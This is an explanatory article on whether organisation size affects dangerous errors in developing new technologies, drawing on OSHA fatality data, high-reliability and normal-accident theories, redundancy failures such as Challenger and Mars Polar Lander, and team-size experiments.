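# How organisation size affects reliability in the safety-critical development of new technologies

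## What organisation size, reliability and safety thresholds mean

Organisations that develop hazardous technologies range from start-ups with a few dozen employees to companies and government agencies with tens of thousands. Safety researchers have long asked whether size affects how often people in these organisations make dangerous errors. The answer matters to lawmakers, who sometimes exempt small organisations from safety rules or apply lighter rules to them. The question is hardest to answer for a technology that nobody yet understands well, such as a new kind of vaccine, rocket or artificial intelligence (AI) system, because its developers must decide what is safe before anyone knows all the ways it can fail.

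Organisation size is the number of people in the whole body that develops a technology. It is easy to count, but many other things rise with it. Large developers usually have more money and more developer experience, meaning a record with earlier products of the same kind. They also tend to build more complicated products, which can go wrong in more ways. RAND, an American research institute, cites a survey from the early 1980s in which 2% of workplaces with 8 to 99 workers employed safety or industrial-hygiene staff, compared with 59% of those with 500 or more. If large organisations have fewer accidents, the reason may be their safety staff rather than their size, and a small organisation with enough money could hire such staff too.

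Comparing large businesses with small ones is also partly comparing old with new, because businesses that survive have had time to grow. The trade magazine ISHN reports a Canadian finding that businesses that lasted five years or more had less than half the injury rate of those that lasted two years or less. Perhaps people learn to work safely as a business ages, or perhaps badly run businesses both injure their workers and go bankrupt.

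New technologies also have few trials from which to estimate their reliability. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), describes how engineers tried to find out whether the batteries of two experimental probes would survive hitting Mars at about 200 metres per second. They tested eight cells from an earlier batch, and one suffered structural damage. The review board judged this too little evidence to rely on. One failure in eight is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.3% to 53%. Even ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26%, and it takes about 3,000 uses without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a device fails less than once in a thousand uses.

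Experience with a technology does not always give an organisation the knowledge it lacks. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite the Space Shuttle, whose external fuel tank shed foam during launch. NASA had known of the problem for two decades and still did not fully understand it.

### Reliability, safety and error rate

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes reliability from safety, though people often use the words interchangeably. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its designers specified, for a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule while poisoning its neighbours is reliable but unsafe. A plant that is never built is safe but completely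 unreliable, because it harms nobody and produces nothing.

The loss of Mars Polar Lander shows how reliability and safety can differ in a real design. Each leg had a sensor, and the software was meant to shut off the descent engines when a sensor detected contact with the ground. The legs unfolded while the lander still hung from its parachute, and ground tests showed that this movement could produce a brief false signal of touchdown. The software kept that signal in memory. When it began to act on the sensors, 40 metres above the surface, it would have cut the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. Nobody can be certain, because the spacecraft sent no data during its descent in December 1999, but JPL had little doubt that this was the cause.

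Leveson and colleagues treat the case as one in which every part worked. The sensor noise was normal, the engines responded correctly to commands, and the software did what its requirements specified. JPL was more critical of the software, saying that its designers had meant it to ignore early signals and the programmers had not properly implemented that intention. The two accounts differ on whether a specification includes what the designers meant or only what they wrote. But the written requirements did not mention clearing a false signal before using the sensors, so checking the software against them would not have exposed the fault.

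An organisation can hire more people to test a product against its specification, which may make the product more reliable. But this makes the product safer only if the specification is right, and the specification for a poorly understood technology is likely to contain mistakes.

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, and it is meaningful only if the unit is specified. A company that launches two rockets and loses one has fewer failures than a company that launches a hundred and loses five, but its failure rate per flight is ten times as high. Dulac and colleagues hold that a fair comparison of organisations uses accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation. Large organisations do more of nearly everything, so raw accident counts usually make them look worse than they are.

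The choice of which errors to count can also reverse a comparison. *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia*, an analysis of 15 years of data, attributes 51.9% of injury claims to large businesses and only 16.6% to small ones. Yet small businesses had 42.8% of the deaths and large ones 21.6%, so a claim from a small business was about six times as likely to involve a death as one from a large business. Small businesses may have worse accidents, or they may leave more of their minor ones unreported, which is harder to do with a death. RAND leans towards the second explanation, having found a similar pattern in California, where sites with fewer than 20 workers had 52% of reported deaths but 38% of reported hospital admissions. Similarly, a developer of new technology that reports few incidents may have few, or it may not be looking for them.

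### Team, site and firm

"Small" can describe a team, a site or a firm. A team is the people who work together directly on one task, a site is a single place of work, and a firm is the whole organisation, with all its sites. A large firm can have small teams, so its headcount doesn't show how many people work on a particular task. Two large organisations, JPL and its contractor Lockheed Martin Astronautics, developed Mars Polar Lander, but only about ten people at JPL oversaw the work, and many key technical areas had one person each. The review board considered the resulting lack of discussion among colleagues a major problem.

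The best evidence that the choice of measure matters comes from a study of ordinary workplaces. *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?* (Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) used 17,481 deaths that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigated between 1992 and 2001. Earlier research had established that small sites were dangerous, but not whether the danger came from the small site or from the small firm that often owned it. The study therefore calculated death rates for each combination of site size and firm size. It left out highway crashes and assaults, which OSHA generally does not investigate.

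Taken on its own, firm size seems to give a simple answer. In the fuller account of the work, RAND puts the rate in manufacturing at 7.06 deaths per 100,000 workers for firms with fewer than 20 people and 1.30 for firms with 1,000 or more. But a firm of 19 people can only have small sites, whereas most employees of a very large firm work at bigger ones. Once the authors compared sites of the same size, the pattern changed. These are the manufacturing rates from Mendeloff and colleagues, in deaths per 100,000 workers, for four of their seven bands of site size:

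| Workers at the site | Firm of 1–19 | Firm of 20–49 | Firm of 50–99 | Firm of 100–249 | Firm of 250–499 | Firm of 500–999 | Firm of 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site of 1–19 | 3.4 | 21.7 | 24.3 | 22.7 | 14.5 | 21.4 | 8.2 |
| Site of 20–49 | – | 2.3 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Site of 50–99 | – | – | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Site of 250–499 | – | – | – | – | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

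Down each column, the death rate mostly falls as site size increases, with the steepest drop among the smallest sites. Along each row, for sites with fewer than 100 workers, the rate was lowest in the smallest firms, though at sites with 50 to 99 workers they tied with the largest firms. The highest rates were at small sites belonging to firms of 20 to 999 people. At sites with more than 100 workers, the smallest firms no longer had an advantage, and the rate was usually highest in firms that consisted of that one site.

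The good record of the smallest firms, compared with the largest, depends heavily on whether manufacturing includes logging, an industry of tiny firms and very dangerous work. The published rates closely match those RAND gives for manufacturing without logging. With logging included, the rate for the smallest firms at the smallest sites doubles to 6.87, only a little below the 7.71 for small sites of the largest firms. Mid-sized firms with small sites have a bad record either way, although some of their rates are based on few deaths (24 over ten years, in one case).

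RAND also ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor with the others held fixed, on a different sample of manufacturing plants from 1984 to 1995. After controlling for trade-union membership and distance from cities, it found that the smallest firms had a lower death rate than the largest at every site size, including the big sites where the simpler tables had shown the opposite. Together, the two analyses don't support the idea that small size itself makes firms dangerous, but they are less clear on whether it makes them safer.

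The paper's only explanation for a protective effect is that the owner of a small firm is often on the premises and may feel more responsible for the workers than a hired manager would, though it acknowledges having no prior evidence for this. It also suggests that a firm with several sites may have more trouble coordinating them, which could offset what it gains from its safety specialists. The apparent effect of site size may be partly due to differences in the work. A steel mill with 50 workers probably does different work from one with 1,000, and if the riskier jobs tend to be at small sites, the work rather than the size of the site would explain some of the deaths there.

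Safety engineers have understood these hazards for generations: getting caught in machines, being struck by objects, falling and touching live wires. In roughly two-thirds of the manufacturing deaths, OSHA cited a serious violation of an existing standard. Developers of a new technology have to discover a hazard before anyone can write a standard for it, and close supervision by the owner may help much less when the owner does not know what to watch for. The study also puts every firm with 1,000 or more workers into one group, so it cannot distinguish a firm of 1,000 from one of 100,000. Its warning about measurement still applies to new technologies, because the size of a site and the size of its firm can have opposite effects on the same workers.

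OSHA's rules use both site size and firm size. The agency exempts sites with fewer than 11 workers from routine inspections, but it considers the size of the whole firm when setting fines and offers a consultation programme to firms with fewer than 500 workers. A ten-person branch of a 300-person manufacturer is therefore exempt from routine inspection, like a ten-person family business, although the branch belongs to a group with about four times the death rate.

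### How many errors survive

Size can plausibly help and hurt at the same time. More people working on a more complicated product make more decisions, and so more mistakes, but a larger organisation can also afford more people to look for them. A little arithmetic makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose that developing a product involves N consequential decisions, each of which could lead to serious harm if somebody gets it wrong. People get a share e of them wrong. The work then passes through k independent checks, and the reviewers at each check miss a share m of the errors that reach them. Then:

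**expected surviving errors = N × e × mᵏ**

If a small developer makes 200 consequential decisions with an error rate of 1% per decision, it makes an average of two errors. One check that misses 30% of errors leaves an average of 0.6. A larger developer with the same error rate makes 1,000 decisions and an average of ten errors, but it has three such checks, which leave 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.27. In this example, the larger developer's product has fewer than half as many remaining errors, even though the developer made five times as many.

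If the second and third reviewers overlook exactly what the first overlooked, their checks add nothing, and the large developer is left with 10 × 0.3 = 3 errors. Both developers then let through errors in 0.3% of their decisions, but the large one makes five times as many decisions, so its product contains five times as many surviving errors. If errors occur independently, the chance that at least one survives is about 45% for the small developer, 24% for the large one with three working checks, and 95% for the large one whose extra checks add nothing.

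To keep surviving errors down to the smaller developer's 0.6, the larger developer needs its second and third checks together to catch at least 80% of the errors that the first one missed. This is fairly demanding, since errors that get past one competent reviewer are likely to be hard to catch.

"Independent" has two meanings here. In the organisational sense, an independent check is a review by people who did not do the work and do not answer to those who did. The formula makes the stronger assumption that a miss at one check does not make a miss at the next more likely, which is often false when reviewers share training, assumptions or information. Before Mars Polar Lander arrived, a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts had listed a false touchdown signal among the ways the landing could fail. They had no concerns about it after they all relied on the same contractor's description of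 the software and its testing.

Redundancy means having more than one component, person or team able to do a job or catch a mistake. Its weakness is common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason. The Space Shuttle Challenger had backup seals in its booster rockets, but Leveson and colleagues point out that the failure of the primary seal led to the failure of the backup. The backup had also helped persuade managers that a launch in cold weather would be safe. In the formula, an extra safeguard can raise e, the rate at which people make errors in the first place, if it makes them more willing to take risks.

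The numbers above only illustrate which quantities matter, and a developer of new technology would struggle to estimate any of them. Even with no change in staff numbers, inexperience could double the small developer's error rate to 2% and its surviving errors to 1.2. At the original error rate and with the same staff, paying outsiders for an independent second check would reduce surviving errors to 0.18, below the large developer at its best. The formula ignores how severe errors are and how many people they affect, so a minor fault in a product that a hundred people use counts the same as a fatal one in a product that millions use. It also assumes that reviewers can recognise an error when they see one. If they compare the work only with its specification, and the specification is wrong, then m for that error is close to 1 and further checks of the same kind hardly help.

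### Risk limits and coverage thresholds

A risk limit is the highest probability or expected amount of harm that a rule permits, such as the maximum allowed chance that a rocket launch kills a bystander. A developer of any size can meet or break it.

A coverage threshold is the size, revenue or amount of computation above which a rule applies to a developer. OSHA, for example, exempts sites with fewer than 11 workers, and some AI laws exempt small developers. A developer below the threshold is exempt however dangerous its product is, so a size threshold protects the public only to the extent that small developers pose less danger.

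## Aircraft carriers and air traffic control: the theory of high-reliability organisations

Some large organisations run hazardous technologies for long periods with almost no serious failures. In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying how they do this, and named them high-reliability organisations. The group included Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the US Marine Corps; Gene Rochlin, a physicist by training; and Karlene Roberts, who studied behaviour in organisations. Their work led to high-reliability theory, the view that the right practices and culture can prevent accidents even when the technology is complicated and dangerous.

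In *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, Bourrier (2011) writes that the group began with three cases: the US air traffic control system, the power operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, *Enterprise* and *Carl Vinson*. They later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Over three years, researchers joined the carriers for five to ten days at a time, watched from different parts of the ship and learned some of the jobs themselves.

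### The safety record

A carrier houses and feeds about 6,000 people, according to *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the theory. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes a crew that seems badly suited to dangerous work. Most members were young and inexperienced, half the officers left each year, and almost the entire crew changed about every 40 months.

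Their most precise figures concern the arresting gear, the cables that stop an aircraft as it lands. The crew must set four engines below the deck, which absorb the aircraft's energy, for the weight and speed of each arriving plane. If an engine is set for too heavy a plane, the cable can pull out the tailhook, and if it is set for too light a plane, the plane can roll off the end of the deck. By April 1987, *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft.

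Experienced sailors thought perhaps six or seven such serious errors had occurred in the whole US fleet over 20 years. From this the researchers estimated a rate of about one per million settings, or one per 250,000 landings. They considered this roughly comparable to the chance of a mid-air collision on a domestic airline flight.

These rates are very low, but the fleet's rate depends on sailors' memories. The record of *Enterprise* alone is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to three per million. The figures also cover only one of the many things that can go wrong in a landing. Dulac and colleagues point out that carrier landings as a whole have a high accident rate compared with many other hazardous activities, although the Navy usually blames the pilot.

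It is also unclear how good a record has to be. Roberts suggested counting an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that in most hazardous work a disaster is possible every second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation could have an accident every day and still pass this test.

### How a carrier crew catches mistakes

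Rochlin and colleagues attribute much of the carriers' reliability to redundancy among people. As a plane approaches, up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening to the radio channel on which the crew confirms the arresting-gear settings. Experienced listeners know what the routine should sound like, so they react almost at once to any departure from it, even though they do not follow every word.

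A calculation shows how such checks could make serious errors so rare. Suppose that the crew gets one setting in a thousand wrong, and that each of three people who check it misses one error in ten. If their misses are independent, only one setting in a million stays wrong after the checks. Nobody knows the real figures, because the crew does not record errors that somebody corrects in time.

The Navy also designed the settings to be independent. The four engines are in different compartments, and a separate team sets each one by hand, so a confused sailor can normally get only one wrong. All four could be wrong if the control tower misidentified the plane, so the Navy put further checks in the tower.

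Space on a ship is scarce, so the Navy cannot add a spare person for every job. It relies heavily on people who have other main duties but know enough to take over in an emergency. It also runs some units below full capacity so that they can absorb the work of a unit that fails.

Authority on the flight deck differs from the formal chain of command. Even the lowest-ranked sailor has the right and the duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Officers may criticise the decision afterwards, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, another study of two nuclear-powered carriers, also found that men at the lowest levels could make important decisions. According to high-reliability theory, authority moves in a crisis to whoever knows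 most about the problem.

Leveson and colleagues doubt that the right to stop work is effective everywhere. A sailor can safely abort a landing because the sky around a carrier is usually almost empty, so the plane can go round again. At busy airports, pilots who abandoned a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilots could not see the whole situation, and the remedy was to change the procedures or the runways. The right to stop work is most useful when stopping is safe, as it generally is for a rocket before launch.

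Training never ends on a carrier. New sailors arrive even in the middle of a deployment, and nearly everyone is learning one job while teaching another. Rochlin and colleagues came to see the high turnover as partly an advantage, because newcomers question old habits and the crew is less likely to become complacent. But this works only if the crew has enough time to practise. When the Navy cut just two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, the crew had to finish its training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment.

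Karl Weick, an organisational theorist who worked with the group, and his co-authors later reduced the theory to five hallmarks. The essay *High reliability organizations* explains them roughly as follows:

- Preoccupation with failure: people look for weak signs of trouble and learn from near misses.
- Reluctance to simplify: they don't dismiss a strange event as another case of something harmless.
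- Sensitivity to operations: senior managers know what is happening where the work is done.
- Commitment to resilience: the organisation can keep working, or recover, after something goes wrong.
- Deference to expertise: the people who know most about a problem have the most influence over it, whatever their rank.

The hallmarks are habits of mind more than rules, so they are hard to measure. According to the essay, they also omit some things that other safety writers consider important, such as a powerful safety executive who is independent of the managers responsible for production.

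### Large organisations and small crews

None of this is a claim that large organisations are safer than small ones. Bourrier lists six questions that the Berkeley group set out to answer, and none is about the effect of size. The group's original cases were all large organisations, or parts of them, with substantial resources, so it is hard to know which of their practices a small organisation could copy.

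Some of these practices need little money or staff. A company of 30 people can let anyone stop a test, refuse to punish false alarms and teach its engineers enough about each other's work to notice mistakes. It may find some of this easier than a large organisation does, because one engineer may understand most of the product. On an aircraft carrier, Rochlin and colleagues write, no single person can know every task needed to fly aircraft safely.

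Other practices depend on having a large organisation behind the crew. A carrier can stay reliable despite high turnover because experienced petty officers move among similar ships and many of its officers have served on other carriers. A navy with one ship would not have this supply of experienced people. A start-up can hire experienced staff from elsewhere, but only if somebody else has already built something similar. Long periods of practice also cost money without producing anything to sell.

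The good record belongs to particular units and may not extend to the rest of the organisation. *Organizing for Reliability* warns that the original researchers studied parts of larger organisations, and that these parts were not necessarily representative of the whole. For example, *Enterprise*, which had no recorded loss from a million arresting-gear settings, ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, during an event that combined two exercises usually run separately. Rochlin and colleagues thought the difficulty of the combined exercise may have been partly responsible.

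Nuclear submarines have much smaller crews than aircraft carriers. *A Culture of Safety* (Eccles, 2014) records that USS *Thresher* had 112 crew and 17 civilians aboard when it sank in 1963. Its crew was about a fiftieth the size of a carrier's. The US Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme meant to keep submarine hulls watertight and ensure that crews can recover if flooding begins. Leveson and colleagues (2009) report that the Navy had not lost a submarine through hull failure in the programme's 45 years. They call this an astounding success, though a narrow one, since the programme does not cover other dangers.

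Bierly, Gallagher and Spender (2008), in *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations*, treat the US attack submarine programme as a high-reliability organisation and compare it with the Russian programme. *Innovation decision making in high-risk organizations* (2014) makes a similar comparison for 1970 to 1996 and concludes that only one of the two programmes achieved high reliability while innovating. A blog post from Oxford University Press connects the American approach to the loss of *Thresher*, after which safety dominated the US Navy's decisions. It contrasts this with the approach of the Soviet Navy, which knew it was the weaker force.

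Both programmes belonged to huge state organisations, so a difference between large and small organisations cannot explain why their results differed. The submarines show that a team of about a hundred can operate a very hazardous machine reliably. But that team is part of a large organisation, the Navy, which trains its sailors, oversees the design of its vessel and checks its hull. Neither the carrier research nor the submarine research compares small and large organisations that run the same technology.

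A small crew can also lose good habits quickly. According to the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003), two men on the submarine *Greeneville* failed to question their commanding officer, although their jobs required them to, and the vessel went from high to low reliability within hours.

### Normal accidents

The main rival to high-reliability theory is normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, and in that sense normal, in technologies that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects others,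 leaving little time or slack to contain a problem.

At Three Mile Island, a small fault grew into a crisis while the operators misunderstood what the plant was doing. Perrow did not think better operators would have solved the underlying problem. The usual response to such an accident is to add safety devices, but these add more parts that can interact unexpectedly. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

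The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Most pairs may never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Perrow's two properties belong to the technology, so a small company with a complicated, tightly coupled product faces the same difficulty as a large one. But if large developers tend to build more complicated products, the theory predicts that they will have more of these accidents, even if their staff are just as careful.

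Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity makes accidents more likely but find that Perrow's ranking of industries fits the evidence badly. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He put manufacturing in the safest category, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that the classification might be circular, because an industry's low accident rate could have influenced his judgement that it was simple.

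Engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so a controller who makes a mistake usually has time to correct it. Dulac and colleagues think its safety supports Perrow's theory, since the system lacks the properties he thought dangerous. On this view, the Berkeley researchers had found organisations whose technology had little complexity or tight coupling to overcome.

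### When extra safeguards reduce safety

Bourrier credits the political scientist Scott Sagan with starting the debate between the two theories. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined near misses in the handling of American nuclear weapons and sided largely with Perrow. Leveson and colleagues observe that the same incidents can support either side, because they may show how lucky the United States was or how well its many safeguards worked.

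Sagan's challenge to redundancy matters most for organisation size, because a large organisation's most obvious advantage is that it can afford more checkers. Sagan argued that extra guards and checkers can fail together for the same reason, that each may leave the work to the others, and that having them may encourage people to take bigger risks. If so, a large organisation could spend more on checking and end up less safe.

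A shared cause can defeat redundancy. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off three newly installed oil plugs. Three engines protect an aircraft well against a random fault in one of them, but not against a mistake that the same people make on all three.

An added safeguard can also create a hazard. Engineers installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

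Responsibility becomes diffuse when people assume that somebody else is doing the job. Leveson and colleagues describe the danger that two decision-makers who share control of a process will each think the other has taken the necessary action. They cite earlier work suggesting that accidents are most likely where such responsibilities overlap. This is awkward for high-reliability theory, because overlapping responsibilities were among the things the Berkeley group admired on carriers. Laboratory experiments can test more directly whether people work less hard when others share a task.

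Both a shared cause and bolder operation contributed to the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986, when a backup rubber O-ring seal failed along with the primary one. If each ring had a 1% chance of failing on a launch, and the failures were independent, both would fail on one launch in 10,000. But if the first ring's failure always caused the second to fail, both would fail on one launch in 100, and the second ring would add no protection.

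The second ring made managers more willing to launch in cold weather, an effect that an assessment of the hardware alone would also have missed. A backup that halves the chance of disaster under given conditions brings no benefit if managers respond by accepting conditions that are twice as dangerous.

High-reliability researchers did not accept that they were naive about this. In a reply to Sagan, summarised by Bourrier, La Porte denied that the two theories were competitors and presented the Berkeley work as a continuation of Perrow's. Rochlin regretted the label "high-reliability organisation", which seemed to imply a fixed standard of performance, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. Perrow was not persuaded and accused the researchers of becoming too close to the organisations they studied.

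The carrier study, published six years before Sagan's book, already contains partial answers to the specific objections. Separate teams in separate compartments make a shared failure less likely. Sailors work in view of colleagues who know their jobs, and officers benefit when the whole unit does well, so people have less reason to leave a problem for someone else. Constant turnover and training discourage overconfidence. These answers are plausible for a crew that performs the same visible task hundreds of times a day, but weaker for the managers of a development project, who may make an important decision once and not learn for years whether it was right.

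Leveson and colleagues argue that the two camps were discussing different kinds of failure, so I don't think their work shows which camp was right.

Redundancy works against random faults in individual parts, particularly when the system leaves time to respond. It does little against design mistakes, because every copy of a part shares them. They add that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. It is usually better to remove the hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one or by simplifying the design. A small developer can do this as well as a large one, and does not need a large staff of checkers.

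### From familiar technology to new technology

Developers of new technology mostly need protection against design mistakes, and here the lessons of the carriers are hardest to apply. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 that high-reliability organisations make decisions with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", and that their technical processes are relatively stable and well understood. Leveson and colleagues reply that standard safety methods can lower the risk fairly easily when an organisation knows nearly everything about its technology, and that the difficult cases are those in which it does not.

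According to Dulac and colleagues, the Space Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, including some with backups. At any time, NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force, which allowed flights to go ahead although engineers had not fully resolved a potential problem. If NASA had waited for the kind of knowledge a carrier crew has, the Shuttle would never have flown. Bourrier notes that the Berkeley researchers never considered NASA a high-reliability organisation.

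A further problem is that the researchers chose organisations for their excellent records and did not check whether organisations with bad records had the same practices. Some of the good records may also be luck. If 100 organisations each had a 50% chance of a major accident in any decade, about 25 would get through two decades without one. A researcher who studied only those 25 would find many good practices, but could not tell whether the other 75 had them too.

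Carriers in peacetime also face unusually little conflict between safety and their other goals. If the weather is bad, the captain can postpone flying without serious consequences. A company that postpones a product may lose customers to a competitor, and one that is short of money may not survive the delay. Public agencies face such pressure too. Before the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA gave its Shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station.

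Rushing may not save much time. Leveson and colleagues simulated NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, and found that attempts to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, mainly because engineers had to redo more of their work. The attempts also made the design much less safe. These results depend on the modellers' assumptions about how engineers respond to pressure.

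Carrier aviation was once a new technology, and its early history is probably more relevant to developers than its later record. After 1946, the US Navy had to learn to operate jets, which were faster and heavier than propeller aircraft, and then to use an angled flight deck. Rochlin and colleagues write that no books explained how to fit the new equipment into existing routines, and that crews could learn only at sea. The first developer of a technology has no equivalent of the Navy's written guidelines, which Rochlin and colleagues call a "book of historical errors" because they mostly forbid actions that have already turned out badly.

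The researchers expected even a very large organisation to suffer from this lack of experience. In 1987 the Soviet Union was fitting out a large new carrier, and its navy had never operated one. They predicted that it would need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and that some people would die unless it was remarkably lucky. The researchers admired the US Navy and offered no casualty figures to support this forecast. But it follows from their account of why carriers are safe, in which years of practice with the same kind of ship matter more than the number of people aboard.

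The submarine research suggests one way to innovate without giving up that experience. Bierly and colleagues attribute the US Navy's success partly to a "platform strategy" of introducing innovations in modules, which avoided disrupting the processes that made its submarines reliable. When most of a vessel is familiar, the crew and engineers have fewer new interactions to discover at once. The method requires a proven design, which the developer of an entirely new technology does not have.

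## Experiments on team size and error

Experimenters can randomly assign people to teams of different sizes and give every team the same task. Large teams then have no systematic advantage in experience, money or equipment, so a difference in results is probably due to size. Comparisons of navies or factories can't rule out such advantages. But the experiments are less realistic, because the teams are small, their members are usually strangers, and the work seldom takes more than an hour or so.

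### Effort and collaboration

People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Many of the classic experiments used simple tasks such as pulling a rope, shouting or clapping. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) looked for social loafing in crisis mapping, in which volunteers read social-media posts after a disaster and mark the damage on a map for relief agencies.

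The researchers recruited workers online and formed 47 teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 people. Each team had an hour to go through the same 1,567 tweets about a typhoon that struck the Philippines in 2012. Members had to pick out the tweets about damage, write a report on each event, place it on a map and correct mistakes in existing reports. They could message each other, but nobody told them how to organise the work.

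Members of the largest teams put in roughly 30% less effort than people who worked alone. They also shifted to easier work, spending about half as much time classifying and locating events and more time discarding irrelevant tweets, which took only a click. They did this even though their pay depended on both the team's results and their own active time, and they knew the researchers were monitoring them. This gives some experimental support to Sagan's concern that several checkers may each leave the work to the others, even when they have a financial reason to do their share.

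But people in larger teams also collaborated more. In the largest teams, the average report had the equivalent of more than two equal contributors, so more people had a chance to notice a mistake in it.

To measure errors, the researchers compiled a list of 49 events that they could verify. Larger teams found a greater share of these events, a measure known as recall. The share of a team's reports that were correct, known as precision, showed no consistent trend with team size. For a developer searching for hazards, a false alarm wastes time, but overlooking a hazard is usually the worse mistake because it can kill someone.

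A team of 32 has far more working hours than one person, so this comparison favours the team. For a fairer comparison, Mao and colleagues pooled the reports of people who had worked alone to create artificial teams. At small sizes, these artificial teams generally did better than real ones, as would be expected from social loafing. With 16 or more people, the real teams did better, averaging 0.535 on a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, against 0.348 for the artificial teams.

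People working alone found more of the events, but nobody reconciled their conflicting reports. This was a weakness because each event had only one correct report and many possible wrong ones. A developer might find more hazards and also resolve conflicting reports by having people search separately before they meet to compare lists. The evidence on large teams is thin because there were only four teams at each of the three largest sizes.

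Loss of effort reduces the value of extra reviewers. Suppose that a reviewer working alone catches 70% of errors, and that a 30% cut in effort lowers this proportionally, to 49%. If their misses are independent, two such reviewers would let through 0.51 × 0.51 = 26% of errors, compared with 30% for one reviewer working alone. Loafing would then cancel most of the benefit of the second reviewer, but two reviewers would still catch more errors than one. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a pair, because the 30% reduction occurred in the largest teams.

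### When a group beats its best member

A small organisation may have one excellent engineer to work on a difficult problem, while a larger one can add several colleagues. It is therefore useful to compare a group with its best member, since almost any group will do better than a weak member.

Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, used a code in which ten letters stand for ten numbers. In each round, solvers propose a sum in letters and receive the answer in letters. For example, if A stands for 3 and D for 4, the answer to A + D is whichever letter stands for 7. They then guess part of the code and learn whether they are right.

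Groups of three, four and five cracked the code in fewer rounds than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Pairs needed more rounds than the larger groups, but groups of four and five did no better than groups of three on this problem.

Code-breaking suits groups because a member who sees the answer can prove it to the others. Psychologists call this "truth wins". A group designing a new technology has this advantage only when somebody can show that a design is dangerous, which may require a test that nobody has run or thought of.

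Groups also seem to need a sufficiently hard problem. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) asked people to assign imaginary students to rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and some could not share a room or live next to each other. Adding students, rooms and rules made the problem more complex without changing its nature. According to *Empirica*, which describes the experiment's software, participants first worked alone and later in teams that communicated by text, so the researchers could measure each person's ability beforehand.

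Groups were more efficient than even their most efficient members on the complex problems, but not on the simple ones. However, efficiency here includes speed, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform a group of individuals working alone?* explains that the groups' increasing speed outweighed a decline in the quality of their solutions. A developer choosing a safe design would usually prefer a slower group with better solutions, so this result is weak evidence that groups make fewer dangerous errors on complex work.

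A later experiment with the same kind of problem weakens it further. In *Better together*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) tested 85 people, either alone or in online groups of three who could talk to each other. The simple version had six students to assign to four rooms under two rules, and the complex version had eight students, six rooms and eight rules. The score depended on the quality of the solution, with 100 points off for each broken rule. Groups scored higher than individuals on the simple problems and lower on the complex ones.

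This looks like the opposite of what Almaatouq and colleagues found, but the two results may be partly compatible, since groups can be quick and still produce worse solutions. The later experiment was also small, with only 21 people, or seven groups of three, in each group condition. The researchers had planned for 152 participants.

Similar problems have produced such different results that one task can't show whether groups are better in general. *The Task Space* therefore compared 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity, with 1,231 people working alone or in groups of three or six. Depending on the task, groups performed anywhere from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual. For creative tasks, the advantage of a group depended on whether people could objectively verify the answers. The effect of team size on error therefore depends partly on the task, and a developer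 who adds people to every task will improve performance on some and worsen it on others.

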